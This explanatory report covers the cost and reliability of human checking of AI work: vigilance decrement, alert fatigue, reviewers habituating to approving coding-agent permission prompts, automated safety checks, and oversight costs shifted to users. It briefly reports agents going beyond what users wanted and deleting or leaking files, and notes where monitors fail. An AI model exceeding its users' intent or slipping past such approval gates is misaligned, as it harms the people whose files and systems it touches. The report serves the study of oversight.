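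The paper derives a gap between what AI can do cheaply and what people can afford to check from these two costs. A firm can safely hand over a task only if AI does it for less than a person would and checking it fits the firm's verification budget. The size of the gap depends on the work. People can confirm a mathematical proof or a predicted protein structure without retracing how the AI found it, and Catalini and colleagues accept that such fields are an exception. They also think early AI products spread fastest where a user could judge the result in seconds, as with images and short code snippets.

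Another premise is that firms will use unchecked AI anyway, because much of the harm falls on other people. Experts would then work mainly where mistakes are expensive for the firm itself, as in medicine, finance and defense, and would check samples elsewhere. This part of the shortage exists because firms don't pay for all the harm their mistakes cause. Catalini and colleagues recommend stricter liability and mandatory insurance, which would give firms a reason to buy more checking.

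Catalini and colleagues combine verified AI work with human judgment in a formula where more of either always raises output, so human checking isn't an absolute limit. If the two count equally, doubling the verified AI work raises the economy's effective labor by 41% with no extra human judgment. Growth hits a ceiling only if the share of AI work that people can verify shrinks as fast as the amount of AI work grows. The researchers expect that share to fall towards zero because AI output can grow without limit and human time can't, but this assumes that only people do the checking.

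AI could do some of the checking. Catalini and colleagues distrust this approach because a checker that resembles the drafter may miss the same errors. Suppose a human reviewer and an AI checker each catch 60% of errors. If their misses are independent, 16% of errors escape both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 40% escape, and the second check adds only false confidence. An office can plant errors to measure where a real pair falls between these two figures.

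The supply of human checkers can also change. Catalini and colleagues argue that it will shrink, because junior staff learn judgment by doing the routine work that AI takes over, and because experts' corrections become training data for their replacements. But a higher price for expert attention also gives employers a reason to train more experts. Catalini and colleagues partly agree, and recommend simulated cases for beginners to practice on. Training takes years, though, and an employer who pays for it may lose the trainee to a competitor, so the supply may respond slowly.

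Making each check easier could work much sooner. Catalini and colleagues expect tamper-proof records of how an AI system produced its output, and publicly available models that outside researchers can test, to help. In the claims office with 20 valuable contracts, a tool that cut the review of a draft from 6 minutes to 3 without letting more errors through would let the reviewer read everything with 24 minutes left over. The value of another minute would fall from $2 to zero. With three more contracts a day, the reviewer would again run out of time, and another minute would be worth $4, because each three-minute review would still avoid $12 of losses.

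## Fatigue: how repeated review loses its value

The claims office's figures are based on an assumed error detection rate of 60% throughout the day, from the reviewer's first draft to the 72nd. If this rate drops, each review still costs $6 but prevents less harm. People usually attribute such a drop to fatigue, a word they use for at least four different problems.

| Problem | What happens | What brings it on |
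|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Detection falls the longer a person keeps watching | Time on the task without a break |
| Low-prevalence effect | People miss more of the things they are looking for | The things they are looking for seldom appear |
| Alarm fatigue | People dismiss warnings, including important ones | Most warnings turn out not to matter |
| Habituation to approving | People approve by reflex | A long run of approvals that caused no trouble |

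The remedies differ too. A break may restore someone who has watched for too long, but it doesn't help when the problem is rare errors or unhelpful warnings.

### Watching for a long time

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft missed more and more German submarines as their watch went on, although they were well trained and motivated. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why, and built a test that imitated a radar screen. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a pointer moved around a blank white dial one step every second and skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes. Participants had to report each skip, about one movement in a hundred, and some did this for two hours.

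*Vigilance and Target Detection* (National Academies Press) reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. Experiments with many other tasks have since found the same pattern, usually with at least half of the final loss occurring in the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth also tried several remedies. People who took a half-hour break after their first half hour recovered fully. A phone call encouraging participants to try harder brought a sharp improvement, but telling them to expect more signals at a certain time had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, add that feedback on performance could reduce or even remove the decline. In a newer experiment, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people's ability to tell targets from everything else fell over an 18-minute task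 by about 1.1 standard deviations without feedback and 0.4 with it.

Reviewers can come to catch fewer errors for two reasons. They may get worse at telling real errors from the background, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. Or they may notice as much as before but adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they want stronger evidence before they object. A claims reviewer with a stricter criterion would catch fewer errors and also raise fewer needless objections, so an office that counts both the errors caught and the needless objections can get some idea of which is happening.

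In 1995, Judi See and colleagues combined 42 studies covering 138 experimental conditions. Klein and Feltmate report that sensitivity fell between the start and end of the session in the vast majority of conditions, by 0.71 on a scale close to standard deviations. That contradicted reviews from the 1970s, which had found that people mostly became less willing to report a signal. The dispute has since reopened because people raise so few false alarms in these experiments that sensitivity is hard to estimate. Someone who stops looking for a while reports nothing, which can show up as lost sensitivity in the usual calculation.

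It is also unclear how much of this applies to reading documents. Mackworth's pointer moved 3,600 times an hour, and a skip was gone in a second. The claims reviewer sees nine drafts an hour and can reread any of them. See and colleagues found that task speed often affected the loss of sensitivity. For one common type of task, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at the slowest speeds to about 1.0 at the fastest.

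### What happened in breast screening

The largest test of vigilance in real work comes from medicine. In England, two specialists independently read each woman's screening mammograms, in batches of about 35 women. If readers tire and both work through a batch in the same order, both are least alert for the same women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested reversing the second reader's order, so that no woman came last for both readers. For each batch, a computer decided at random whether the second reader used the same order as the first or the reverse.

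The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centers. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the two readers viewed the mammograms in different orders and in 0.87% when they used the same order. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a decrease of 0.02 percentage points to an increase of 0.04. Earlier data had suggested that reversing the order might find one more cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 points, but the trial makes a gain of that size very unlikely.

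Reversing the order could fail for reasons other than readers staying equally alert, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also looked at how each first reader's decisions changed through a batch. The odds of finding a cancer were practically the same for the first case and the fortieth, but the share of women called back for more tests fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the fortieth case.

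Forty cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for a decline to show, and the trial had not yet counted the cancers that both readers missed. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the same data to follow readers through as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, more than two hours for most readers. They also included cancers found through symptoms in the next three years. Readers still found the same share of cancers. The share of women they called back fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

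This is probably because readers become stricter as they go on. At first they call women back on slight signs, and nearly all the women with such signs whom they later let pass are healthy. A study in Norway found that over the first 100 cases, radiologists found 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women but raised 10 fewer false alarms.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, only four of them from real workplaces. One is the Norwegian study. Another, a brief wartime report on radar operators, found a decline, but a later radar study found none. In the fourth, airport screeners who worked for up to an hour and chose their own breaks spotted as many simulated threats as colleagues who worked for 20 minutes at a time.

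Breast screening is a favorable setting for repeated review. The readers are accredited, read at least 5,000 cases a year, set their own pace and regularly find out which cancers they missed. An office could copy most of these conditions, but a programmer whose agent interrupts with a permission prompt has none of them.

### Errors that seldom appear

A detection rate can be steady but low. In the 2024 analysis, 19% of the cancers surfaced through symptoms between screenings. Some of these had grown since the mammogram, but readers had presumably missed others. Cancer is equally rare among early and late cases, so comparing the two can't show whether its rarity causes misses.

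In a 2005 experiment summarized in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested the effect of rarity by having people search pictures for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains how this differs from Mackworth's problem. The pointer's skip was over in a moment, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on, so people miss rare targets even when they can look for as long as they like. Radiologists, airport screeners and drivers are all susceptible, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

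One theory, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, is that people who seldom find a target give up each search sooner and become less willing to say one is there, even though they can recognize one as well as ever. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they instead attribute most of the misses to drifting attention.

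The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Having two people search together did not help, nor did making people answer more slowly. The only remedy that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also led them to raise more false alarms.

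Improving the AI system can therefore make reviewers less likely to catch the errors that remain. When 2% of drafts are wrong, the claims reviewer receives a wrong draft about every five and a half hours. At 0.2%, the reviewer would receive one about every seven working days and would probably catch a smaller share of them.

The planted errors that the office uses to measure detection might also help maintain it. Two a day would raise the share of wrong drafts from 2% to about 4.6%, and the reviewer could learn at once whether they had caught each one. But targets were far more common than that during the bursts in Wolfe's experiment, so two a day may be too few to help.

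### Warnings that seldom matter

When a system warns people too often, they can start to dismiss its warnings. Prescribing software alerts doctors when, for example, two drugs may interact, and they can accept or override each alert. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts.

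Many overrides of drug interaction alerts are correct. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 of these alerts in primary care, of which doctors accepted 40%. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode most often and judged 68% of them appropriate. The other 32% exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. A high override rate may therefore mean that most warnings are useless, but some overrides are still dangerous.

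Ancker and colleagues distinguish two reasons people might stop responding to alerts. They might have too much information to sort through in the time available, or they might get used to a particular alert. An overloaded doctor needs fewer alerts, while a doctor who has got used to an alert may respond again if it looks different. The study followed 112 primary care clinicians in New York, who received about 1.6 million alerts over three and a half years.

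The evidence favored overload. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder, and acceptance was also lower when more of the reminders repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although another study that Ancker and colleagues cite found that acceptance fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

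The 30% figure implies that extra warnings can reduce the number that people act on. If each added reminder cuts the acceptance rate by 30%, the number accepted per visit is proportional to

reminders × 0.7^reminders

which is highest at about three reminders a visit. Doubling that to six would reduce the number accepted by about 31%. The median in the study was 3.2 reminders a visit, so the typical clinician was already near the peak. This calculation assumes that the extra reminders cause the lower acceptance. They may not, because the study compared clinicians with one another, and those who receive more reminders may also have more complicated patients.

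### Approving one prompt after another

Permission prompts for coding agents resemble these alerts, except that the expected response is approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and in August 2026 the company gave a figure of 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone can't show that anyone is careless.

To find out what users miss, researchers have to show them a command they should refuse. For its August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what the evaluation was for. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

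Testers refused only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check that now screens actions in Claude Code blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

The check blocked almost every command that the testers refused. It also blocked 800 that they approved, while they refused only 6 that it allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past it. They may have overlooked the same dangers as the check, or the remaining commands may have been harder to recognize as dangerous.

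Anthropic sells the product and published the study to justify changing it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about coding agents, finds it believable that constant confirmation requests make people careless. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent verification of the company's safety claims.

The testers also differed from ordinary users in that they were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, which probably lowered detection. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The size of either effect is unknown.

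The fall from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands caught looks like habituation, but the article doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random time. If it appeared after a fixed time, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts would be those who clicked fastest, and they might have missed it anyway. Habituation during the session also explains only part of the problem, since testers missed 83% of dangerous commands even early on. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, or they may not have known which commands were dangerous.

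Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison avoids the problem of borrowed code, but users choose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval for their riskiest work.

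The automated check performs worse on subtler cases. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

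In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people reviewing real projects on GitHub, the site where many open-source programmers keep their code. Each person reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents, and together they completed 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. The researchers compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half, and the first tenth with the last.

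| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change, by halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approved the change, first and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes, first and last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review, first and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from submission to review, by halves | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

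The longer times probably reflect waiting, not closer reading, because they are measured from when the agent submits the work. The pull requests did not get smaller over the period. Reviewers did not become more lenient in general. In the same projects, the share of reviews that approved human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

Yu and colleagues offer three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code is usually good, so their trust is justified. They may have approved more readily because their backlog was growing, which can be a sensible response. Or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely.

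Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, mainly because approvals rose as comments fell. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate hardly changed wrote about as many as before. They reason that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more but inspect as carefully as before.

Shorter reviews and fewer comments don't necessarily show habituation. In Lijo's model of checking time, a careful reviewer spends less time on each draft as the error rate falls, so justified trust and habituation would both reduce effort. People also write comments mostly when they find something wrong, so if the code improved, comments would fall even if the reviewers read every line.

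People who reviewed several agents' work became more approving of Codex, Copilot and Devin, in each case by 9 to 10 percentage points. This also suggests that the reviewers changed more than the code did, because the shifts should have differed if only one agent had improved. However, all of the main agents were updated during 2025, and they may have improved together.

A direct measure of code quality would distinguish between the explanations, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had none. A company could get one by planting errors in the code it sends for review. If reviewers approve more but still catch the planted errors, their trust has not yet made their reviews less effective.

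### The price of an error caught

A lower detection rate makes every error that a gate catches more expensive. The price is

price per error caught = cost of a review / (error rate × detection rate)

In the claims office, the labor cost per error caught is $6 / (0.02 × detection rate), or $300 divided by the detection rate. The reviewer checks 72 drafts a day, of which 1.44 are wrong on average, and is paid $432 for the time.

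| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Price per error caught | Loss avoided minus labor, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | The office's assumption | $500 | $432 |
| 30% | Break-even | $1,000 | $0 |
| 17% | Anthropic's testers, early in a session | $1,765 | −$187 |
| 13.6% | All of Anthropic's testers | $2,206 | −$236 |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | $6,000 | −$360 |

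An escaped error costs $1,000, so below a detection rate of 30% the gate costs more than it saves.

The three lowest rates come from a very different setting. The testers were looking at single commands in unfamiliar code, whereas the claims reviewer spends six minutes reading a file. The table therefore shows what such a detection rate would cost the office and doesn't predict that its reviewer's rate would fall that far. The breast screening results suggest that a trained specialist who does nothing else may hardly decline.

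The break-even rate also depends on how often the AI system is wrong. If it improved until only 1% of drafts were wrong, the reviewer would have to catch 60% of errors to cover the cost of the reviews. That is the rate the office assumed, so the gate would lose money if the reviewer missed a larger share of errors as they became rarer.

The price per error caught can also be the same for poor review as for good review. Suppose the reviewer approves each draft after 30 seconds and catches 5% of errors. Each review costs $0.50, so each error caught costs $500, the same as with the alert reviewer. But because 95% of errors now escape, labor and escaped errors together cost $1,404 a day, compared with $1,008 for the alert reviewer and $1,440 with no gate. If the reviewer still took six minutes but caught only 5%, the total would be $1,800.

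### Why asking less often may catch more

An average detection rate can hide reviews that aren't worth doing. Suppose the claims reviewer catches 60% of errors in the first 36 drafts, reviewed in the morning, and 20% in the rest, reviewed in the afternoon. After labor, the morning reviews save $216 a day and the afternoon reviews lose $72, so the gate still saves $144 overall. The office would save $72 more a day without the afternoon reviews, although it would catch fewer errors.

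Catching more errors with fewer reviews is harder. If detection depends only on how many reviews have come before, removing reviews at random can't increase the number of errors caught, because even a tired reviewer catches some. The office has to remove items that are mostly safe ones, so that the dangerous ones reach the reviewer earlier.

The testers' figures give a rough idea of how well a filter must choose which commands people review. Suppose a session has 100 prompts, one of them for a dangerous command that is equally likely to come at any point, and that people catch 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. On average they catch 11%. Suppose a filter then approves 80 of the commands without asking. If the dangerous command is among the 20 that remain, people have a 17% chance of catching it. The filter can let as many as 35% of dangerous commands through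 unseen before people catch fewer than they did with all 100 prompts.

Fewer prompts should also weaken the low-prevalence effect if a larger share of them are dangerous, say one in 20 instead of one in 100. People may pay more attention to prompts that usually matter, as the clinicians seemed to do when they received fewer reminders.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off for coding agents. Turan labeled 125 actions as safe, needing approval, or to be blocked, and a language model scored each one for risk. Actions above a chosen score went to a reviewer, and the rest ran without review. The simulated reviewer had a capacity, a fixed number of reviews it could do without making a mistake. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, for example, the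 forty-fifth review had a 60% chance.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was always worse than holding back about a third of them. Sending too few was also dangerous, because the scoring model then let risky actions run.

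This result comes from a simulation and follows from its assumption that a reviewer's attention declines with every review past a limit. Nobody has fitted the curve to real people. Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect, which no human does, and one person decided which actions counted as dangerous. Three versions of a language model, prompted to act as different kinds of reviewer, agreed only moderately when they labeled the same actions. The test also contained mostly hard cases, with only 42 safe actions out of 125. If most prompts in ordinary use are harmless, as the 97% approval rate suggests, the best share to send for review could be much lower than 64%.

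An agent can also ask less often by seeking approval for larger units of work, since one decision about a plan can replace dozens about single commands. Users reject 39% of plans, so they are evidently reading many of them. But a plan doesn't list every command the agent will run, so a careful reader can still miss a dangerous step that comes later.

Any scheme for asking less often depends on the filter that decides which actions people review. Turan's scoring model was too weak to use alone because, to let no dangerous action through, it had to send practically every safe one to the reviewer as well. With a strong filter, it may be better not to ask at all. If Anthropic's check had passed the 89% of dangerous commands it caught to the testers, and they had refused 17% of those, they would have stopped only about 15% of all dangerous commands, compared with 89% when the check blocked them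 outright. People might do better if nearly every prompt they saw were a real danger, but the study didn't test this.

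## Costs that fall on users

A shifted cost is oversight work that a system needs and that someone outside the seller's accounts does without pay. For example, a subscriber who answers permission prompts while building a website at home is unpaid, and no company's accounts include that time. Anthropic paid the testers who answered the same prompts. When a programmer answers them at work, the employer pays for the time, so it counts as labor cost.

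Time spent on unpaid checking is a shifted cost only if the person would not have spent it without the AI system. Some checking doesn't count, because people do it for their own benefit and would do it anyway. US law draws a similar line. The Paperwork Reduction Act makes federal agencies estimate how much of the public's time their forms take up. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Burden and the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2024), the estimate can leave out work that is "usual and customary". The Department of Labor, for example, counted very little burden for one set of records because state employment services need to keep them anyway.

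### Approving commands and correcting chatbots

A person who reads a command before an agent deletes a folder is protecting their own files, as they would when deleting it by hand. But most prompts concern harmless commands that nobody working alone would stop to check. Answering them is work shifted to the user, who is sorting safe commands from dangerous ones for the system. When software does the sorting, the seller can pay for it. The automated check in Claude Code uses extra tokens, and in August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for them.

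A customer who has to correct a company's chatbot is doing work that a paid clerk would once have done. If the chatbot records the wrong policy number and the customer spends 15 minutes getting it changed, nearly all of that time is work the company has shifted to the customer. A customer who double-checks a correct answer because a lot of money depends on it does so for their own benefit.

### Supervised driving

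Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla reported in October 2024 that its customers had driven more than 2 billion miles with the system. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 67 million hours of supervision, which customers provided unpaid in cars they had bought.

Whether those hours count as work shifted to the customer depends on the comparison. The customer would have spent the same time driving an ordinary car, so supervision takes no extra time. But a robotaxi passenger can read or sleep, while this customer does all the supervision the system needs.

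The driver also bears the consequences of a lapse. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than 2 million vehicles to strengthen the warnings in Autopilot, its simpler driving assistant. When the US road safety regulator closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. By contrast, when Mercedes-Benz launched Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 for slow motorway traffic, it let drivers look away from the road and accepted responsibility for the system's driving while it was on.

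### Volunteer maintainers

People who maintain open-source software often review AI-written work that they never asked for. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, wrote that the project was receiving about two reports of security flaws a week. About 20% were "AI slop", meaning low-quality generated text, and only about 5% had turned out to describe real flaws. Three or four members of the security team each spent at least half an hour on every report, and sometimes up to three hours. Some of them might have only three hours a week for curl.

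Even if three people each spend only half an hour on a report, the team spends 1.5 hours per report and 30 hours for every real flaw reported. Obvious AI slop takes up only a fifth of that time. Much of the rest goes to other invalid reports, and Stenberg suspected that many of those were also written with AI help.

The curl project paid rewards for real flaws, which gave people a reason to send reports they had not checked. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026 curl ended the rewards, which had led to the discovery of 81 confirmed flaws between 2019 and July 2025.

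The problem extends beyond curl. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that pull requests flagged as slop by maintainers rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Projects rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days. Submitters disclosed AI use in only 14% of cases. The count probably includes mistakes, since some maintainers flagged a pull request only because it looked like AI to them. According to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), a Linux Foundation survey found that large projects receive the most slop and that their maintainers rank burnout as their top concern.

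*My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) describes contributors to the database software Apache DataFusion who submit code they may not have read, which shifts the time spent checking it from the submitter to the maintainers. Some sent more than ten pull requests in a day, so the project limited how many a person can have open.

AI contributions can also save maintainers time. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to one terminal program now involve AI. The early ones were not worth merging, but over the past year most fixes have been close to right. Previously, users sent only a description of the bug, and de Icaza had to find an evening to fix it. Reviewing a roughly correct fix can take less time than writing one, so the maintainer may save time overall even though the submitter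 has not fully checked the fix.

### When ignoring advice makes sense

People often skip checking that they aren't paid to do. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argues that users who ignore security advice are usually making a sensible choice, though security experts have long blamed laziness or ignorance. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year, and each victim spends ten hours recovering. Spread over all users, the loss is six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow takes more of users' time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

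In general, advice is worth following only if

cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Herley applies this to phishing, in which fake websites steal people's passwords. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss across all users was 2.2 minutes a year. Users could protect themselves by reading web addresses carefully, but if this took a minute a day, it would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times the average loss.

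The totals are just as unequal in dollars. Herley values an hour at $14.50, twice the minimum wage at the time. At that rate, a minute a day from each of the 180 million American adults online costs $15.9 billion a year, compared with $96 million for the time that victims spend putting things right. Banks refunded most stolen money, so users gained little from preventing the theft. Herley found no evidence that a browser's warning about a site's security certificate had ever saved a user from harm.

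Herley treats current losses as the most that security advice could prevent, but losses might be higher if nobody followed the advice. This is a minor problem if most people already ignore the advice, as Herley believes. The averages also hide the fact that some people have much more to lose than others. Herley wants experts to count users' time, drop outdated rules and rank the rest by importance, but doesn't encourage anyone to ignore security advice.

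McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, made a similar calculation in 2008. They estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different websites a year, and that a typical privacy policy took ten minutes to read. Reading each policy once would have taken 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day.

"The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies" uses a rate of $35.86 an hour for time at work, twice the average wage, because an employer also pays overheads. For time at home it uses $4.48, a quarter of the wage, based on studies of what people will pay for leisure. The total is $3,534 a person and $781 billion for the country, about 37 times what companies spent on online advertising in the United States in 2007. The result depends heavily on these rates. A third of the reading happens at work, but it makes up 79% of the cost. If all of it happened at home, the cost would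 fall to about $1,090 a person.

Hardly anyone spends those 244 hours, so the $781 billion is what the system of notice and choice would cost if people used it as regulators intended. An approval gate can fail in the same way when users who are supposed to review every command skip the review to save time and accept the risk.

### How governments price unpaid time

The Paperwork Reduction Act measures the public's time in burden hours:

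burden hours = number of people × responses a year × time per response

The time includes reading the instructions and finding the necessary records. *Estimate burden*, a federal guide to the Act, tells agencies to consult a sample of the people who will have to respond. All federal paperwork took 10.5 billion hours in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOGE target*.

The estimates are rough. Government auditors found errors in them and noted that the public seldom comments on them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The White House budget office considers measurements of change more reliable than the absolute figures. The Act covers only information that federal agencies ask for, so software companies don't have to publish such estimates for their prompts.

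The US health department has a standard rate for converting unpaid time into dollars. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) starts with the median wage of $24.43 an hour and subtracts about 17% for tax, which leaves $20.27. For paid time, the department doubles the pre-tax wage to cover benefits and overheads, which gives $48.86 for the median worker.

*Valuing Time in U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (Baxter, Robinson and Hammitt, 2017), a report for the department, gives the reasoning behind the lower rate. Someone who chooses an hour of leisure over an hour of paid work gives up their take-home pay, so the leisure must be worth at least that much to them. But many people can't choose their hours, and retired people may have no wage to give up. The value also depends on how unpleasant the task is. Baxter and colleagues still consider wages the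 most defensible basis for valuing time spent on paperwork, since most studies of what people would pay to save time concern travel and recreation.

Suppose a chatbot at the claims office records the details of each claim, and one customer in ten spends 15 minutes correcting it. With 72 claims a day, customers spend 1.8 hours on corrections, worth $36.49 at the unpaid rate. The office's accounts don't include this cost, which comes to 51 cents a claim, about as much as the office pays to run the AI system.

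### A day of approval prompts

Anthropic says that permission prompts asked users for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Suppose each one takes 20 seconds to read and answer. For 100 prompts at home, the cost is

100 × 20 seconds = 2,000 seconds = 0.556 hours

0.556 hours × $20.27 = $11.26

| Prompts a day | Time | Cost at the unpaid rate | Cost at the paid rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 minutes | $3.38 | $8.14 |
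| 100 | 33 minutes | $11.26 | $27.14 |
| 300 | 100 minutes | $33.78 | $81.43 |

The 20-second figure is an assumption, and the table leaves out the time it takes to get back to other work. Most programmers also earn more than the median wage, so the paid column understates what an employer would lose.

Under Herley's condition, if a home user catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, answering 100 prompts a day is worthwhile only if dangerous commands would otherwise cost that user more than $83 a day on average ($11.26 / 0.136). That equals a $10,000 loss about every 120 days of use. Few hobby projects with a backup face losses like that, so a hobbyist who stops reading prompts is probably making a sensible choice. A user who caught every dangerous command would break even if such a loss happened once every 888 days.

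The comparison with phishing is imperfect. Banks refund stolen money, but users have no such remedy for deleted files. Some harm also falls on other people. If an agent leaks a company's passwords, the company's customers may suffer more than the person who approved the command, and that person doesn't take the customers' losses into account. On the other hand, users now have alternatives that take almost no time, such as automated checks and backups, so prompts are useful only for the protection they add to these.

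### How users respond

Many users have turned off much of the approval process themselves. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval prompt. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all approvals.

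A narrow rule, such as one that allows a project's tests to run, saves time at little risk. But 5% of users had rules that allow any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. In the first case, nearly every user with a rule has in effect removed the approval gate for shell commands, and in the second, about half have.

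*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of AI agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Missing or uninformed user review was one of the causes in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent run without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do (some reports involved both). A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains, so reading the prompt more carefully would have taken the user more time without adding protection.

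The damage was permanent in 40% of the reports that showed whether the user could recover. These figures don't measure the risk of skipping approvals, because people post about lost files and rarely about days when nothing went wrong. The software around the model contributed to 218 reports, more than users did, and the model itself contributed to 168.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them all at once. During the run, it prompts the user only about sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without it and interrupted the user less. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes at the end.

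Interviews suggest that people often reduce their checking deliberately. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when they were short of time, when little was at stake or when the system had done well before. One said that when rushing, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality." By Herley's argument, this is a sensible trade-off. But another participant said that when really busy, they might not notice they had stopped checking. Some realized only after something visibly went wrong, as when an AI system cited an article that did not exist. People who don't know they have stopped checking can't be making this trade-off, so Herley's argument explains only part of the behavior.

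### What users gain from the same minutes

Users can also benefit from the time they spend on oversight, because they keep control over the result and learn how it works. One interview participant said that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything. Others valued saving time and effort that they could spend on something else.

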